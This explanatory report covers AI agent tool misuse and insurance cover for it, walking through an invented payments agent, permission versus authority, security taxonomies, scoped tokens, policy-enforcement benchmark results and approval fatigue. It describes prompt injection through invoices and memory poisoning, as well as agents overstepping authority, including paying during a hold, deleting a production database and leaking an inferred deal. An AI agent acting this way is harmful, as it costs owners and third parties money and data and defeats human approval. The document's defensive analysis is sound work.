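# Tool misuse and unauthorised actions by AI agents: the kinds of incident, the permissions behind them, and what insurance covers

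## How does an AI agent act on real systems, and what does insurance pay for?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other software. A chatbot can explain why an invoice is overdue, while an agent with access to the company's bank account can pay it. The term is used loosely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies it to anything from a single program to layers of agents that hand tasks to one another. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) draws the distinction that is useful for insurance, between the risk that a system gives a bad answer, which a person may or may not act on, and the risk that the system itself acts and causes the loss directly.

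Large businesses have expanded their use of AI agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was using agents beyond experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures rely on what respondents said about their own employers. They also don't measure how much power the agents have, so an agent that sorts support tickets and an agent that pays suppliers both count.

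### From a goal to a payment

In an invented example, a wholesaler of kitchen equipment gives an agent much of an accounts clerk's work. The agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, edits supplier records (names, addresses, bank details) and issues payments. The wholesaler has given it three rules: pay only invoices that match a purchase order, pay nothing above $10,000 without the finance manager's approval, and change no bank details until a member of staff has phoned the supplier.

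The language model inside this agent cannot touch a bank account. It takes in text and puts out text, and other software does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, is blunt about it: "The model never runs anything on its own." What makes the system an agent is a loop:

1. **A goal.** An employee, or a timer, starts the run with an instruction such as "process today's supplier invoices".
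2. **The text the model reads.** A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles one long text. It contains the goal, the wholesaler's three rules, a list of the available tools with the inputs each accepts, and whatever earlier steps have fetched, for instance a supplier's email and the invoice attached to it.
3. **A proposed tool call.** The model outputs a structured request: the name of a tool ("issue payment") and its arguments (supplier 114, $8,400, invoice 2207). At this point no money has moved.
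4. **Execution under a credential.** The harness extracts the arguments and sends them to the payment system, along with a credential that identifies the agent or the wholesaler. The payment system checks the credential and pays.
5. **The result.** A confirmation or an error message comes back, the harness adds it to the text, and the model reads the whole again. It then proposes another call or produces a final answer, which ends the loop.

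Only the fourth step acts on real systems, and it is ordinary software. A programmer can add a check there that refuses any payment above $10,000, whatever the model proposes. The wholesaler's rules are in the text of the second step, and the model usually follows them but can break them.

Some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers rather than the customer's systems. The servers sometimes execute several calls in a row, and the customer's software normally receives the details only after the calls have run. A check in the wholesaler's harness can therefore stop a payment that the harness executes, but not a search that has already run on Anthropic's servers.

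### Keys and connections

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, such as "create a payment" or "list unread messages". A token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it holds certain rights. With many kinds of token, any program that has a copy can use those rights. A connector is ready-made software that links an agent to one service, such as a mailbox or an accounting package.

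The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, so developers do not have to write a new link for every pairing of agent and service. It has spread quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, although this figure does not show how many businesses use them.

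Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that MCP controls who may do what through OAuth, an older standard for creating tokens and delivering them to the programs that need them. Most people have met OAuth as the screen that asks whether one app may read the calendar in another. The MCP specification also tells applications to obtain a user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Whether anyone approved a given payment therefore depends on how the developer built the application and how the owner set it up.

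### Permission and authority

Suppose the wholesaler's payment token works for any payee and any amount up to the account balance. This is the agent's *permission*, meaning what its credentials technically allow it to do. Its *authority* is narrower and covers only what the owner has agreed it may do, here set by the three rules, whether or not software enforces them.

Now the agent pays $60,000 to an account number it took from an email, without making a telephone call or getting the finance manager's approval. Its permissions allow the payment, but it had no authority to make it. The payment system worked correctly, because it received a valid request with a valid token, and its log shows nothing unusual.

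*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to its file systems so that the agent can install security patches. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both. But the user had no right to order the deletion of the logs and could not have deleted them directly. Whether the deletion was authorised depends on the user's rights as well as the permissions the owner gave the agent. An agent that serves many people therefore needs some way to tell whose authority it is exercising at each step.

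Booth and colleagues put several open questions to the industry, which has no standard answers yet. They ask how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle delegation when it acts on somebody's behalf. They also ask how an owner can grant an agent the fewest rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

That last question largely explains why permissions are wider than authority. An agent with a narrow token fails as soon as it has to deal with a supplier who invoices through a different portal, and somebody has to stop and fix it. A broad token works on the first day and avoids such interruptions. In another of the hypothetical cases from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions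 only once, at deployment. Broad access also increases the possible loss because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, the damage that an agent's failure can do grows with the permissions its user has granted.

This gap is a problem for insurers because "unauthorised" can mean two things. The wholesaler can say that the $60,000 payment was unauthorised because it broke the rules. The insurer can reply that the wholesaler issued the token, the token allowed the payment, and no unauthorised person or program entered any system. Both descriptions are accurate, so a policy that covers "unauthorised" transactions without defining the term could lead to a dispute. Zhu argues that an insurer should care less about whether a company uses AI than about what authority the company has delegated, which approvals must come before an action, and which systems the agent can modify.

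### What an insurance policy promises

First-party insurance pays for harm to the policyholder's own money, property, systems or operations. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for harm to somebody else, and it typically covers the cost of lawyers as well as damages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that businesses that build or use agents need both.

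For example, if the wholesaler's agent sends $60,000 to the wrong account, the lost money is a first-party loss. If the agent wrongly marks a small supplier as fraudulent and emails other firms to say so, the supplier may sue, and that claim falls under liability insurance. The division can also leave a gap in cover. A payment to the wrong account does not normally settle the debt, so the wholesaler still owes the real supplier $60,000, and liability insurers do not usually pay a debt that the policyholder owed anyway.

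Five terms decide whether an insurer pays, and how much:

- The **trigger** is the event that must occur before a policy pays. It may be a break-in to a computer network, the discovery of a theft, or a claim that a customer makes during the policy year.
- An **exclusion** removes a stated cause or type of loss from the cover, even when the trigger has occurred.
- The **limit** is the most the insurer will pay, usually for all claims in a year taken together. Once claims have used it up, the policyholder bears the rest.
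- A **sublimit** is a lower cap on one type of loss.
- The **retention** is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears first. A deductible does much the same job, but under a self-insured retention, as Trout and colleagues explain, the policyholder typically also manages that part of the claim itself, including any legal defence.

The sublimit often matters more than the policy's overall limit. Suppose the wholesaler has a policy with a $5 million limit, a $100,000 sublimit for misdirected payments and a $25,000 retention, and its agent misdirects $200,000. If the policy requires the insurer to deduct the retention from the loss first, $175,000 remains, but the sublimit caps the payment at $100,000 and the wholesaler bears the other $100,000. If the insurer must deduct the retention from the sublimit instead, it pays $75,000. The $5 million limit doesn't affect either payment. Both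 results assume that the loss meets the policy's trigger and that no exclusion applies, which an advertisement for the policy will rarely settle. The policy's wording governs a dispute, but only a paid claim shows how an insurer has applied that wording to a real loss.

Most business policies in force don't mention AI. Cover is *silent* when a policy neither includes nor excludes losses that AI causes, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. Cover is *affirmative* when the policy expressly includes such losses, as some newer policies for AI agents do. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in silent cover as of March 2026. The estimate can only be rough, because their report also quotes a complaint that insurers lack the data to know how exposed they are. The lead author also works for Artificial Intelligence Underwriting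 Company, which has a commercial interest in affirmative cover. It is still plausible that most of the exposure is silent, because insurers began to mention AI in their policies only recently.

### The four ordinary policies

Four kinds of business policy come up whenever an agent causes a loss. The triggers below are the usual ones, and individual wordings differ.

| Policy | What it is for | Whose loss it covers | Usual trigger |
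|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware, network outages and the cost of responding to them | The policyholder's own, and liability to others | A security failure, a privacy breach or an outage |
| Errors and omissions (E&O) | Mistakes, oversights or negligence in the policyholder's professional services | Liability to others | A claim against the policyholder during the policy period |
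| Crime | Theft of money or property by employees or outsiders, including some fraudulent transfers | The policyholder's own | The theft, or its discovery, during the policy period |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal injury such as defamation | Liability to others | Injury, damage or an offence such as defamation during the policy period |

Tech E&O is the version of E&O insurance for technology companies, and it covers the products and services they sell. In Britain and the rest of Europe, the general form of E&O is called professional indemnity insurance.

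Insurers designed these policies for losses caused by an intruder, a negligent professional, a thief or an accident that hurts someone. An agent can cause a loss without any of them. Suppose the wholesaler had never set its $10,000 rule, and the agent misreads a decimal point and pays an honest supplier $84,000 instead of $8,400. Nobody has broken into a network or stolen anything. The wholesaler was paying its own bill, so no client has a complaint about its services, and no third party has suffered injury or damage. If the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the difference, the wholesaler has lost $75,600 and may find that none of the four policies, in its ordinary form, covers the loss.

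## What kinds of failure are there?

Two questions sort most of the losses that an AI agent can cause: whether someone outside the business brought the action about, and whether the agent acted on the systems its owner gave it or on something else. The answers largely determine whether a loss looks like a crime or an accident, and whether the policyholder or a third party loses money.

An action is a *manipulated action* if an outsider caused it, whichever systems it affected. The outsider may have stolen the agent's credentials, compromised one of its tools, or used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. If no outsider was involved and the agent acted on systems or people beyond those its owner gave it to work with, it is an *out-of-scope action*.

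The remaining incidents are those in which an agent does harm without an attacker, on systems it was supposed to use. The first two questions don't distinguish between these incidents, so a third is needed. The third question is whether the harm came from changing a system or moving money, which is an *erroneous action*, or from disclosing or using data in a way that its owner, or the person it describes, did not allow, which is *data misuse*. For example, deleting a customer list is an erroneous action, and emailing it to the wrong customer is data misuse. The deletion damages data belonging to the agent's owner, while the email exposes the customers and may give them a claim.

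The wholesaler's payments agent could fail in all four ways:

| Class | What the payments agent does | Usual victim | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous action | Confuses two suppliers with similar names, overwrites one's bank details with the other's, and pays the wrong firm | The owner | Lost money, damaged data, interrupted work |
| Data misuse | Answers a supplier's query and attaches a rival's confidential price list | The person or firm the data describes, then the owner | Disclosure, the cost of responding to it, claims by others |
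| Manipulated action | Follows hidden text in an invoice, changes a supplier's bank details and pays a thief | The owner, and anyone whose money or data the owner holds | Stolen money or data, claims by others |
| Out-of-scope action | Finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's own accounts system and cancels a disputed invoice | A third party | Claims by others, legal costs |

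The last two columns give only the usual result, but an erroneous action can harm a customer, and an out-of-scope action can affect another of the owner's systems.

Sending the price list to someone who should not have had it counts as data misuse rather than an out-of-scope action, because the agent used a mailbox its owner gave it and the harm came from what the message disclosed. An agent can also misuse data without sharing a document. OODA Loop's *The agent didn’t leak anything. It just figured something out* describes a hypothetical agent that compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's and correctly infers that an unannounced deal is under way. The agent then mentions the deal in a briefing for someone not cleared to know. This is also data misuse, even though the agent's permissions allowed every step.

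The Frontier Model Forum also separates attacks on agents from accidental harm, but its term "misaligned agent actions" includes hostile inputs, poor instructions and errors that build up over many steps. The broad term makes sense for an engineer, since tighter permissions reduce the damage from all three, but it is much less useful to an insurer that covers theft and excludes mistakes.

### Security lists: OWASP, ATLAS and AIUC-1

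OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a Top 10 for AI agents in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it, according to OWASP (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces the ten entries, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, explains how each one works. The last column below shows the results of the tests above, which are not OWASP's.

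| OWASP entry | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal with an attacker's | Manipulated |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Erroneous, data misuse or manipulated |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent uses or passes on credentials that it should not have | Manipulated, data misuse or out-of-scope |
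| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A poisoned or fake outside component changes what the agent does | Manipulated |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Manipulated or erroneous |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information planted in the agent's memory affects later tasks | Manipulated |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Manipulated |
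| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or attack spreads through linked agents | Erroneous or manipulated |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's assurance was convincing | Manipulated, or erroneous if nobody planted the false assurance |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Any of the four |

On these descriptions, only four of the ten entries (ASI01, ASI04, ASI06 and ASI07) always need an attacker. Tool misuse (ASI02) can happen without one. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as causes, alongside poisoned inputs. So an insurer that learns only that a loss was "ASI02" doesn't know whether anyone committed a crime.

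The list also has no separate entry for data misuse. If an agent sends a price list to the wrong firm and no attacker is involved, the incident has to go under tool misuse. Sotiropoulos's slides show that OWASP's separate 2025 list for language-model applications does have an entry for the disclosure of sensitive information, so a security team would need both lists to record such a case precisely.

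MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). *ATLAS* (2026) divides attacks into 16 tactics and defines each by what "the adversary" is doing, from gathering information about a target to stealing data and disrupting operations. Each tactic includes techniques, which are particular ways of carrying it out. MITRE (2026) reported in May that a recent project had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques as part of an effort to cover agents and language models better.

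One ATLAS technique, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, closely fits the payments agent. PromptRiskDB's unofficial copy of the entry describes adversaries who gain access to an agent and use it to operate its connected tools. The technique would cover an invoice with injected instructions that make the agent pay a thief. If the agent uses the same payment tool to overpay an honest supplier by mistake, none of ATLAS's 16 tactics applies, because there is no adversary. An insurer that used only ATLAS to list an agent's risks would therefore miss three of the four classes of failure.

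AIUC-1 is an insurance-side standard for AI agents from Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Its requirements depend more on what an agent might do than on why. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, works through the example of an agent that "attempts an unauthorized refund or invokes the wrong payment tool". The same AIUC-1 controls on tool use apply whether a fraudster, a confused customer or the model's own error caused the refund.

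For incidents that have already happened, AIUC proposes something more useful than a single list. Institutions would record several things about each incident separately:

- **Source of failure**, such as the model, its data, a tool, an access right, human oversight or malicious use.
- **Failure mode**, such as a technical failure, misuse, an erroneous action or an unauthorised action.
- **Consequence**, such as financial loss, data exposure, service disruption or harm to a customer.

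A misread decimal point would be recorded as a model failure, an erroneous action and a financial loss. A payment triggered by hidden text would have malicious use as its source and financial loss as its consequence. Because each incident gets several labels, an insurer can count all financial losses or only those caused by an attacker. This only works if many firms fill in the same fields, so Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to encourage a standard incident taxonomy.

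### Why one incident collects several labels

A security engineer wants to stop the next attack, so a useful label for a failure points to a defence. Poisoned memory calls for checks on what an agent stores, and forged messages call for a way to verify the sender, even if both would lead to the same stolen payment. A claims handler usually gets involved after the money has gone and has to decide whether the event that triggers cover occurred, whether an exclusion applies and who suffered the loss.

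One of Sotiropoulos's examples shows how differently an engineer and a claims handler can classify the same incident. An attacker plants a false entry in an AI assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the company's policy requirements, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. To the engineer, this is both memory poisoning (ASI06) and human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). The claims handler may see a fraud on an employee, which points to the crime policy, or tampering with a computer system, which points to the cyber policy. If the company was paying bills on a client's behalf and the client sues, the E&O policy is also relevant.

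In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this difficulty to causation. They matched threats from the OWASP and MITRE catalogues to what insurers publicly say about their products, and found that each way of describing the cause points to a different line of insurance. A poisoned document in an agent's reference library can look like a cyber intrusion or like a technology company's professional error. Engineers and insurers also draw different distinctions. Engineers separate direct prompt injection, where a user types in the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where the agent finds it in a document. But Leung and colleagues say that the two almost always occur together for purposes of cover. Social engineering and a cyber attack can look similar to an engineer and still fall under different policies.

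The four classes translate into ordinary policies only roughly:

- **Manipulated actions** lead first to cyber and crime policies. The argument is then likely to be about wording, because the outsider may have done no more than send an email, while the agent used its own valid token. Leung and colleagues give as an example of contested wording the question whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System".
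- **Data misuse** leads to a cyber policy, provided that its privacy trigger includes disclosure without a break-in. If the data belonged to a client, E&O may be relevant too.
- **Erroneous actions** that harm a client are a matter for E&O. When they cost only the owner money, as with the $75,600 overpayment, there may be no ordinary policy to turn to.
- **Out-of-scope actions** tend to produce claims by strangers, so the search starts with liability cover. Which policy is relevant depends on whether the stranger lost data, suffered physical damage or was relying on the owner's professional services.

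### Two hard cases

Suppose the finance manager tells the payments agent to pay nothing until Monday, and on Friday it pays 40 invoices with its own valid token. This is an erroneous action, because nobody manipulated the agent and the wholesaler gave it access to the bank account. The better test of scope is whether the owner connected the agent to that system and gave it a credential to use there, not whether the owner authorised the payment. Owners hardly ever authorise an agent to lose their money, so a test based on authority would put almost every harmful mistake out of scope, and the class would no longer pick out the cases in which strangers get hurt.

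Other schemes would classify the Friday payments differently. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a software vendor's guide to the entry, says that tool misuse includes an agent using a tool in an unsafe or unintended way while staying within its authorised privileges. AIUC's "unauthorised action" would also fit the payments. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classified a well-known incident at the software company Replit, in which a coding agent deleted a production database, under "rogue agents". By the test above, that deletion was an erroneous action if the agent had been working with a credential for the database. However, the label "erroneous" does not show that an agent disobeyed an instruction, and insurance cover may depend on that fact. An incident record should therefore note any breach of authority separately from the class.

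The test also applies to credentials that an agent picks up. In another example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for a company's code repositories, and the token leaks to a second agent that should not have it. An attacker then sends a crafted request, and the second agent makes a private repository public or deletes it, which is a manipulated action. If the second agent had used the token without outside prompting, the action would have been out of scope.

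Mixed causes are harder, because an injected instruction may only worsen an error the agent was already making. For example, the invoice for the agent that reads $8,400 as $84,000 might also contain a hidden instruction from the supplier for software to add a 10% late fee. The agent would then pay $92,400, which is $84,000 too much. The misreading alone would have cost $75,600 and the hidden instruction alone $840. The remaining $7,560 comes from calculating the fee on the misread amount.

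If we first ask what would have happened without the outsider, $75,600 falls under erroneous action and the other $8,400 under manipulated action. If we start with the agent's mistake instead, only $840 is attributed to the supplier's trick. Neither order is obviously right. If the wholesaler has crime insurance but no cover for its own errors, whether it can recover the $7,560 difference depends on which order is used. That will depend on the policy wording and the law on causation.

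### What the classes leave open

The four classes differ in why the agent acted, but a payment log records only that it did. Unless the wholesaler kept the text the model was given before it proposed the payment, a misreading can look identical to a well-hidden prompt injection.

"Outsider" is also an imprecise term. In the firewall example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee without the necessary rights got an agent to delete logs. An employee could also hide an instruction in an invoice. An engineer would see the same attack whoever wrote the instruction, but crime policies often cover theft by employees and fraud by outsiders under separate clauses, with separate limits.

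The class of failure also gives little idea of the size of the loss, which depends largely on the agent's permissions. It doesn't settle how many incidents occurred either. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, after which other agents trust the alert and shut down one system after another. This could be counted as one erroneous action or a dozen. If the policy has a $25,000 retention for each incident, the owner pays $25,000 for one incident and up to $300,000 for twelve.

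## How can an agent's permissions be limited?

The owner of an AI agent can limit its actions at several points in a tool call, from the credential the call uses to the log entry it creates. The Frontier Model Forum recommends enforcing limits on tools and actions from outside the model, where hostile text in an email or invoice cannot override them.

### Identity, scopes and tokens

Giving the wholesaler's payments agent its own account is harder than giving it the login of the clerk whose work it took over, but it avoids three problems. With the clerk's login, the agent would have every right the clerk had, and the bank's log would show the clerk's name beside every payment. The wholesaler also couldn't lock the agent out without locking out the clerk.

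An agent's access can also be limited through its token. In OAuth, a token carries *scopes*, which are named rights such as "read invoices" or "create payments", and a service rejects any request outside them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July revision of the standard's rules, describes how this should work for agents. A tool server rejects a request without a token and should name the scopes it needs. The agent's software should then request only those scopes. If a later task needs more, the software can request a broader token, which is called step-up authorisation. The new request includes the scopes requested earlier, so the agent's access grows over a long run unless somebody replaces the token with a narrower one.

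The rules also tie each token to one server. The agent's software must specify which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. A thief who copies the agent's mailbox token therefore can't use it to pay anyone. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says that both requirements are still widely omitted. The scheme is also optional and covers only connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A tool server that runs locally beside the agent normally takes its credentials from the computer's settings. An insurer therefore can't tell from a company's use of MCP alone whether scopes limit what its agent can do.

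Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends them because requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the receiving service. Short-lived tokens do much less to limit an agent's own mistakes, since its software can often renew the token without human approval.

Scopes are also coarse. A "create payments" scope typically doesn't say whom the agent may pay or how much.

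### Acting for someone else

Suppose a warehouse worker who has no right to pay suppliers asks the payments agent to settle an invoice. The agent does have that right, so the bank accepts the agent's request. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own wider rights for someone who lacks them. The agent that deleted firewall logs in the Australian Signals Directorate's example was also a confused deputy.

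The usual remedy is delegation. The agent presents a token that identifies both itself and the person it is acting for, and the service allows only what both of them may do. The bank would then refuse the warehouse worker's payment. This is hard to arrange because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, OAuth and similar systems assume a single authenticated party, either a person or a machine. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, adds that a typical MCP deployment is more complex than one user connecting to one application, and may cross several organisations. The record of who made the request can be lost at each handover.

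MCP has its own confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers pass requests on to an outside service, using one fixed identity for every program that connects to them. If a user has already approved that identity, the outside service may not ask for consent again when an attacker's program connects through the same server. The attacker can use a stolen authorisation code to get a token that the user never agreed to. The MCP rules therefore require these servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered program before forwarding the request.

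Delegation doesn't stop prompt injection. If a finance employee starts a payment run and hidden instructions in an invoice cause the agent to make a payment, the token for that payment identifies the employee and the agent, who are both allowed to pay suppliers. It doesn't identify the thief who wrote the invoice and has no rights at the bank.

The US government has no finished standard for limiting agents' permissions. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was a first step and imposes no requirements. Attribit ID's *What NIST's AI Agent Governance Work Means for Your Board* lists the paper's five areas as identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and the tracking of data flows. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the intended result as a demonstration and a practical guide built with commercial products. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo,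 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. The project is run by NCCoE, a NIST centre, whose page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invites comments and promises further material on a rolling basis. An insurer can use the five areas as headings for its questions but can't yet require a certificate of compliance.

### A policy for the payments agent

A policy check fills the gap that coarse scopes leave. It is ordinary software that reads the arguments of each proposed call and allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. For the wholesaler, the policy might look like this:

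```
ALLOWED ACTIONS
    read_invoice, read_purchase_order, issue_payment
    refuse everything else

FOR EACH issue_payment(supplier, account, amount, invoice)
    refuse if the supplier is not on the approved list
    refuse if the account is not the one on file for that supplier
    refuse if no purchase order matches the invoice and the amount
    refuse if the invoice has already been paid
    refuse if amount > $25,000
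    refuse if total paid today + amount > $40,000
    ask the finance manager if
        total paid to this supplier today + amount > $10,000
    otherwise pay
```

The agent proposes to pay $8,400 to supplier 114 for invoice 2207. The supplier is on the approved list, the account matches the one on file, and there is an unpaid purchase order for $8,400. The wholesaler has paid $21,000 so far that day, none of it to supplier 114, so this payment would bring the total to $29,400. No rule blocks the payment or requires approval, so the software sends it.

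Later the agent proposes the $60,000 payment to an account number it found in an email. The supplier is genuine, but the account is not the one on file, so the second rule blocks the call. The agent receives an error message and moves on to the next invoice.

Three details of this policy matter more than the exact amounts:

- **The agent can't edit supplier records.** If it could, a hidden instruction could make it change the account on file first and pay afterwards, and the second rule would find a match. The policy leaves changes of bank details to staff, who make them after phoning the supplier.
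- **The approval rule adds up the day's payments to each supplier.** Otherwise the agent could split a $12,000 payment into two of $6,000, and the finance manager would see neither.
- **The check has to control the only route to the bank.** If it runs in the agent's software while the token itself allows any payment, a thief who steals the token can ignore the policy altogether. The payment service could enforce the limits itself, or a separate program could hold the token and make approved payments for the agent.

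### Tests of enforced policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces similar rules but has a language model write them for each task. The model reads the user's request before the agent has opened any outside material, and lists the tools and arguments needed for it. Software then blocks any tool call that isn't allowed by the list. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, compares the new list with the old one. A list that allows nothing extra takes effect at once, but any expansion needs approval. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions.

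The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does ordinary banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data its tools return. The researchers had the system accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, and the share of attacks that succeeded still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The initial list alone, set before the agent read anything hostile, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so it provided most of the protection.

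Enforcement can also block useful work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that, without an attack, an agent completed 76.3% of its ordinary tasks with Progent and 79.4% with no defence. Under attack, it completed more of them with Progent (61.3%) than without it (54.0%).

Later research found larger drawbacks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system from the company Corners that turns a written business policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work. The paper compares it with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a different, smaller model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests two policies with one enforcement system, FORGE. The strict policy refuses consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted material. The other checks where an action's details came from and still permits some consequential actions. CaMeL, a separate design,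 also tracks where data came from.

| Test on AgentDojo | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's own test | None | 39.9% | 79.4% |
| Progent's own test | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| NOMOS comparison, banking only | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| NOMOS comparison, banking only | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS comparison, banking only | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |
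| FORGE comparison | Strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE comparison | Policy based on data's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The three tests used different set-ups, so only figures from the same test are comparable. The NOMOS comparison comes from the company that built the system and included only 16 ordinary tasks. The difference between 62.5% and 70.8% is not statistically significant.

The FORGE result is the most useful for the wholesaler. Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but under the strict one the agent could finish only a third of its tasks. A payments agent reads outsiders' invoices all day, so a rule against acting after reading untrusted material would stop it from paying almost anyone.

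Of the 16 attacks that got past Progent in the NOMOS comparison, 12 involved two requests to pay a bill, neither of which gave the payee's account number. A policy written from such a request can't limit payment to the correct account, so Progent allowed payments to the attacker's. NOMOS stopped these attacks with a rule that allows payments only to payees whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. But the rule also blocked one of the genuine payments, because that payee's account number appeared only in the bill. An approved supplier list would solve both problems if somebody kept it up to date.

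Simpler controls can also stop many attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for a defence in which a model picks the tools a task needs and the system removes the rest. Only 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without the defence. This wouldn't protect the payments agent much, because its ordinary task and the thief's both need the payment tool.

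In most of these tests, an attack can also fail because the model ignores the hidden text, which makes the enforcement look more effective than it is. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of limits on delegation between agents, ruled this out by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, 18 attacks succeeded despite the enforcement, four of them because the policy was incomplete.

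AgentDojo measures protection against attackers, so it is a poor measure of an agent's own errors. Yu and colleagues also ran a test without attackers, in which agents handled airline and retail customers under a written company policy. When the policy was only in its instructions, the airline agent broke it in 66.3% of the calls that changed a record. When NOMOS enforced the rules, the rate was 2.6%. In retail, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A more lenient reading of one rule about customer confirmation lowers the airline agent's 66.3% to 36.8%.

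Writing correct rules takes substantial work. When a model first translated the written policies into rules, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. Automatic checks had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

### How well people review requests

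The rule that sends larger payments to the finance manager helps only if the manager notices the bad ones. The evidence is discouraging, although most of it comes from coding agents and simulations rather than finance departments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's results, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline engineers call *approval fatigue*. Anthropic used the test to argue for its classifier, so an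 independent repeat would be valuable.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them.

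Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the help. But 12 of them also let it read their recent bank transactions, which nobody had asked it to do.

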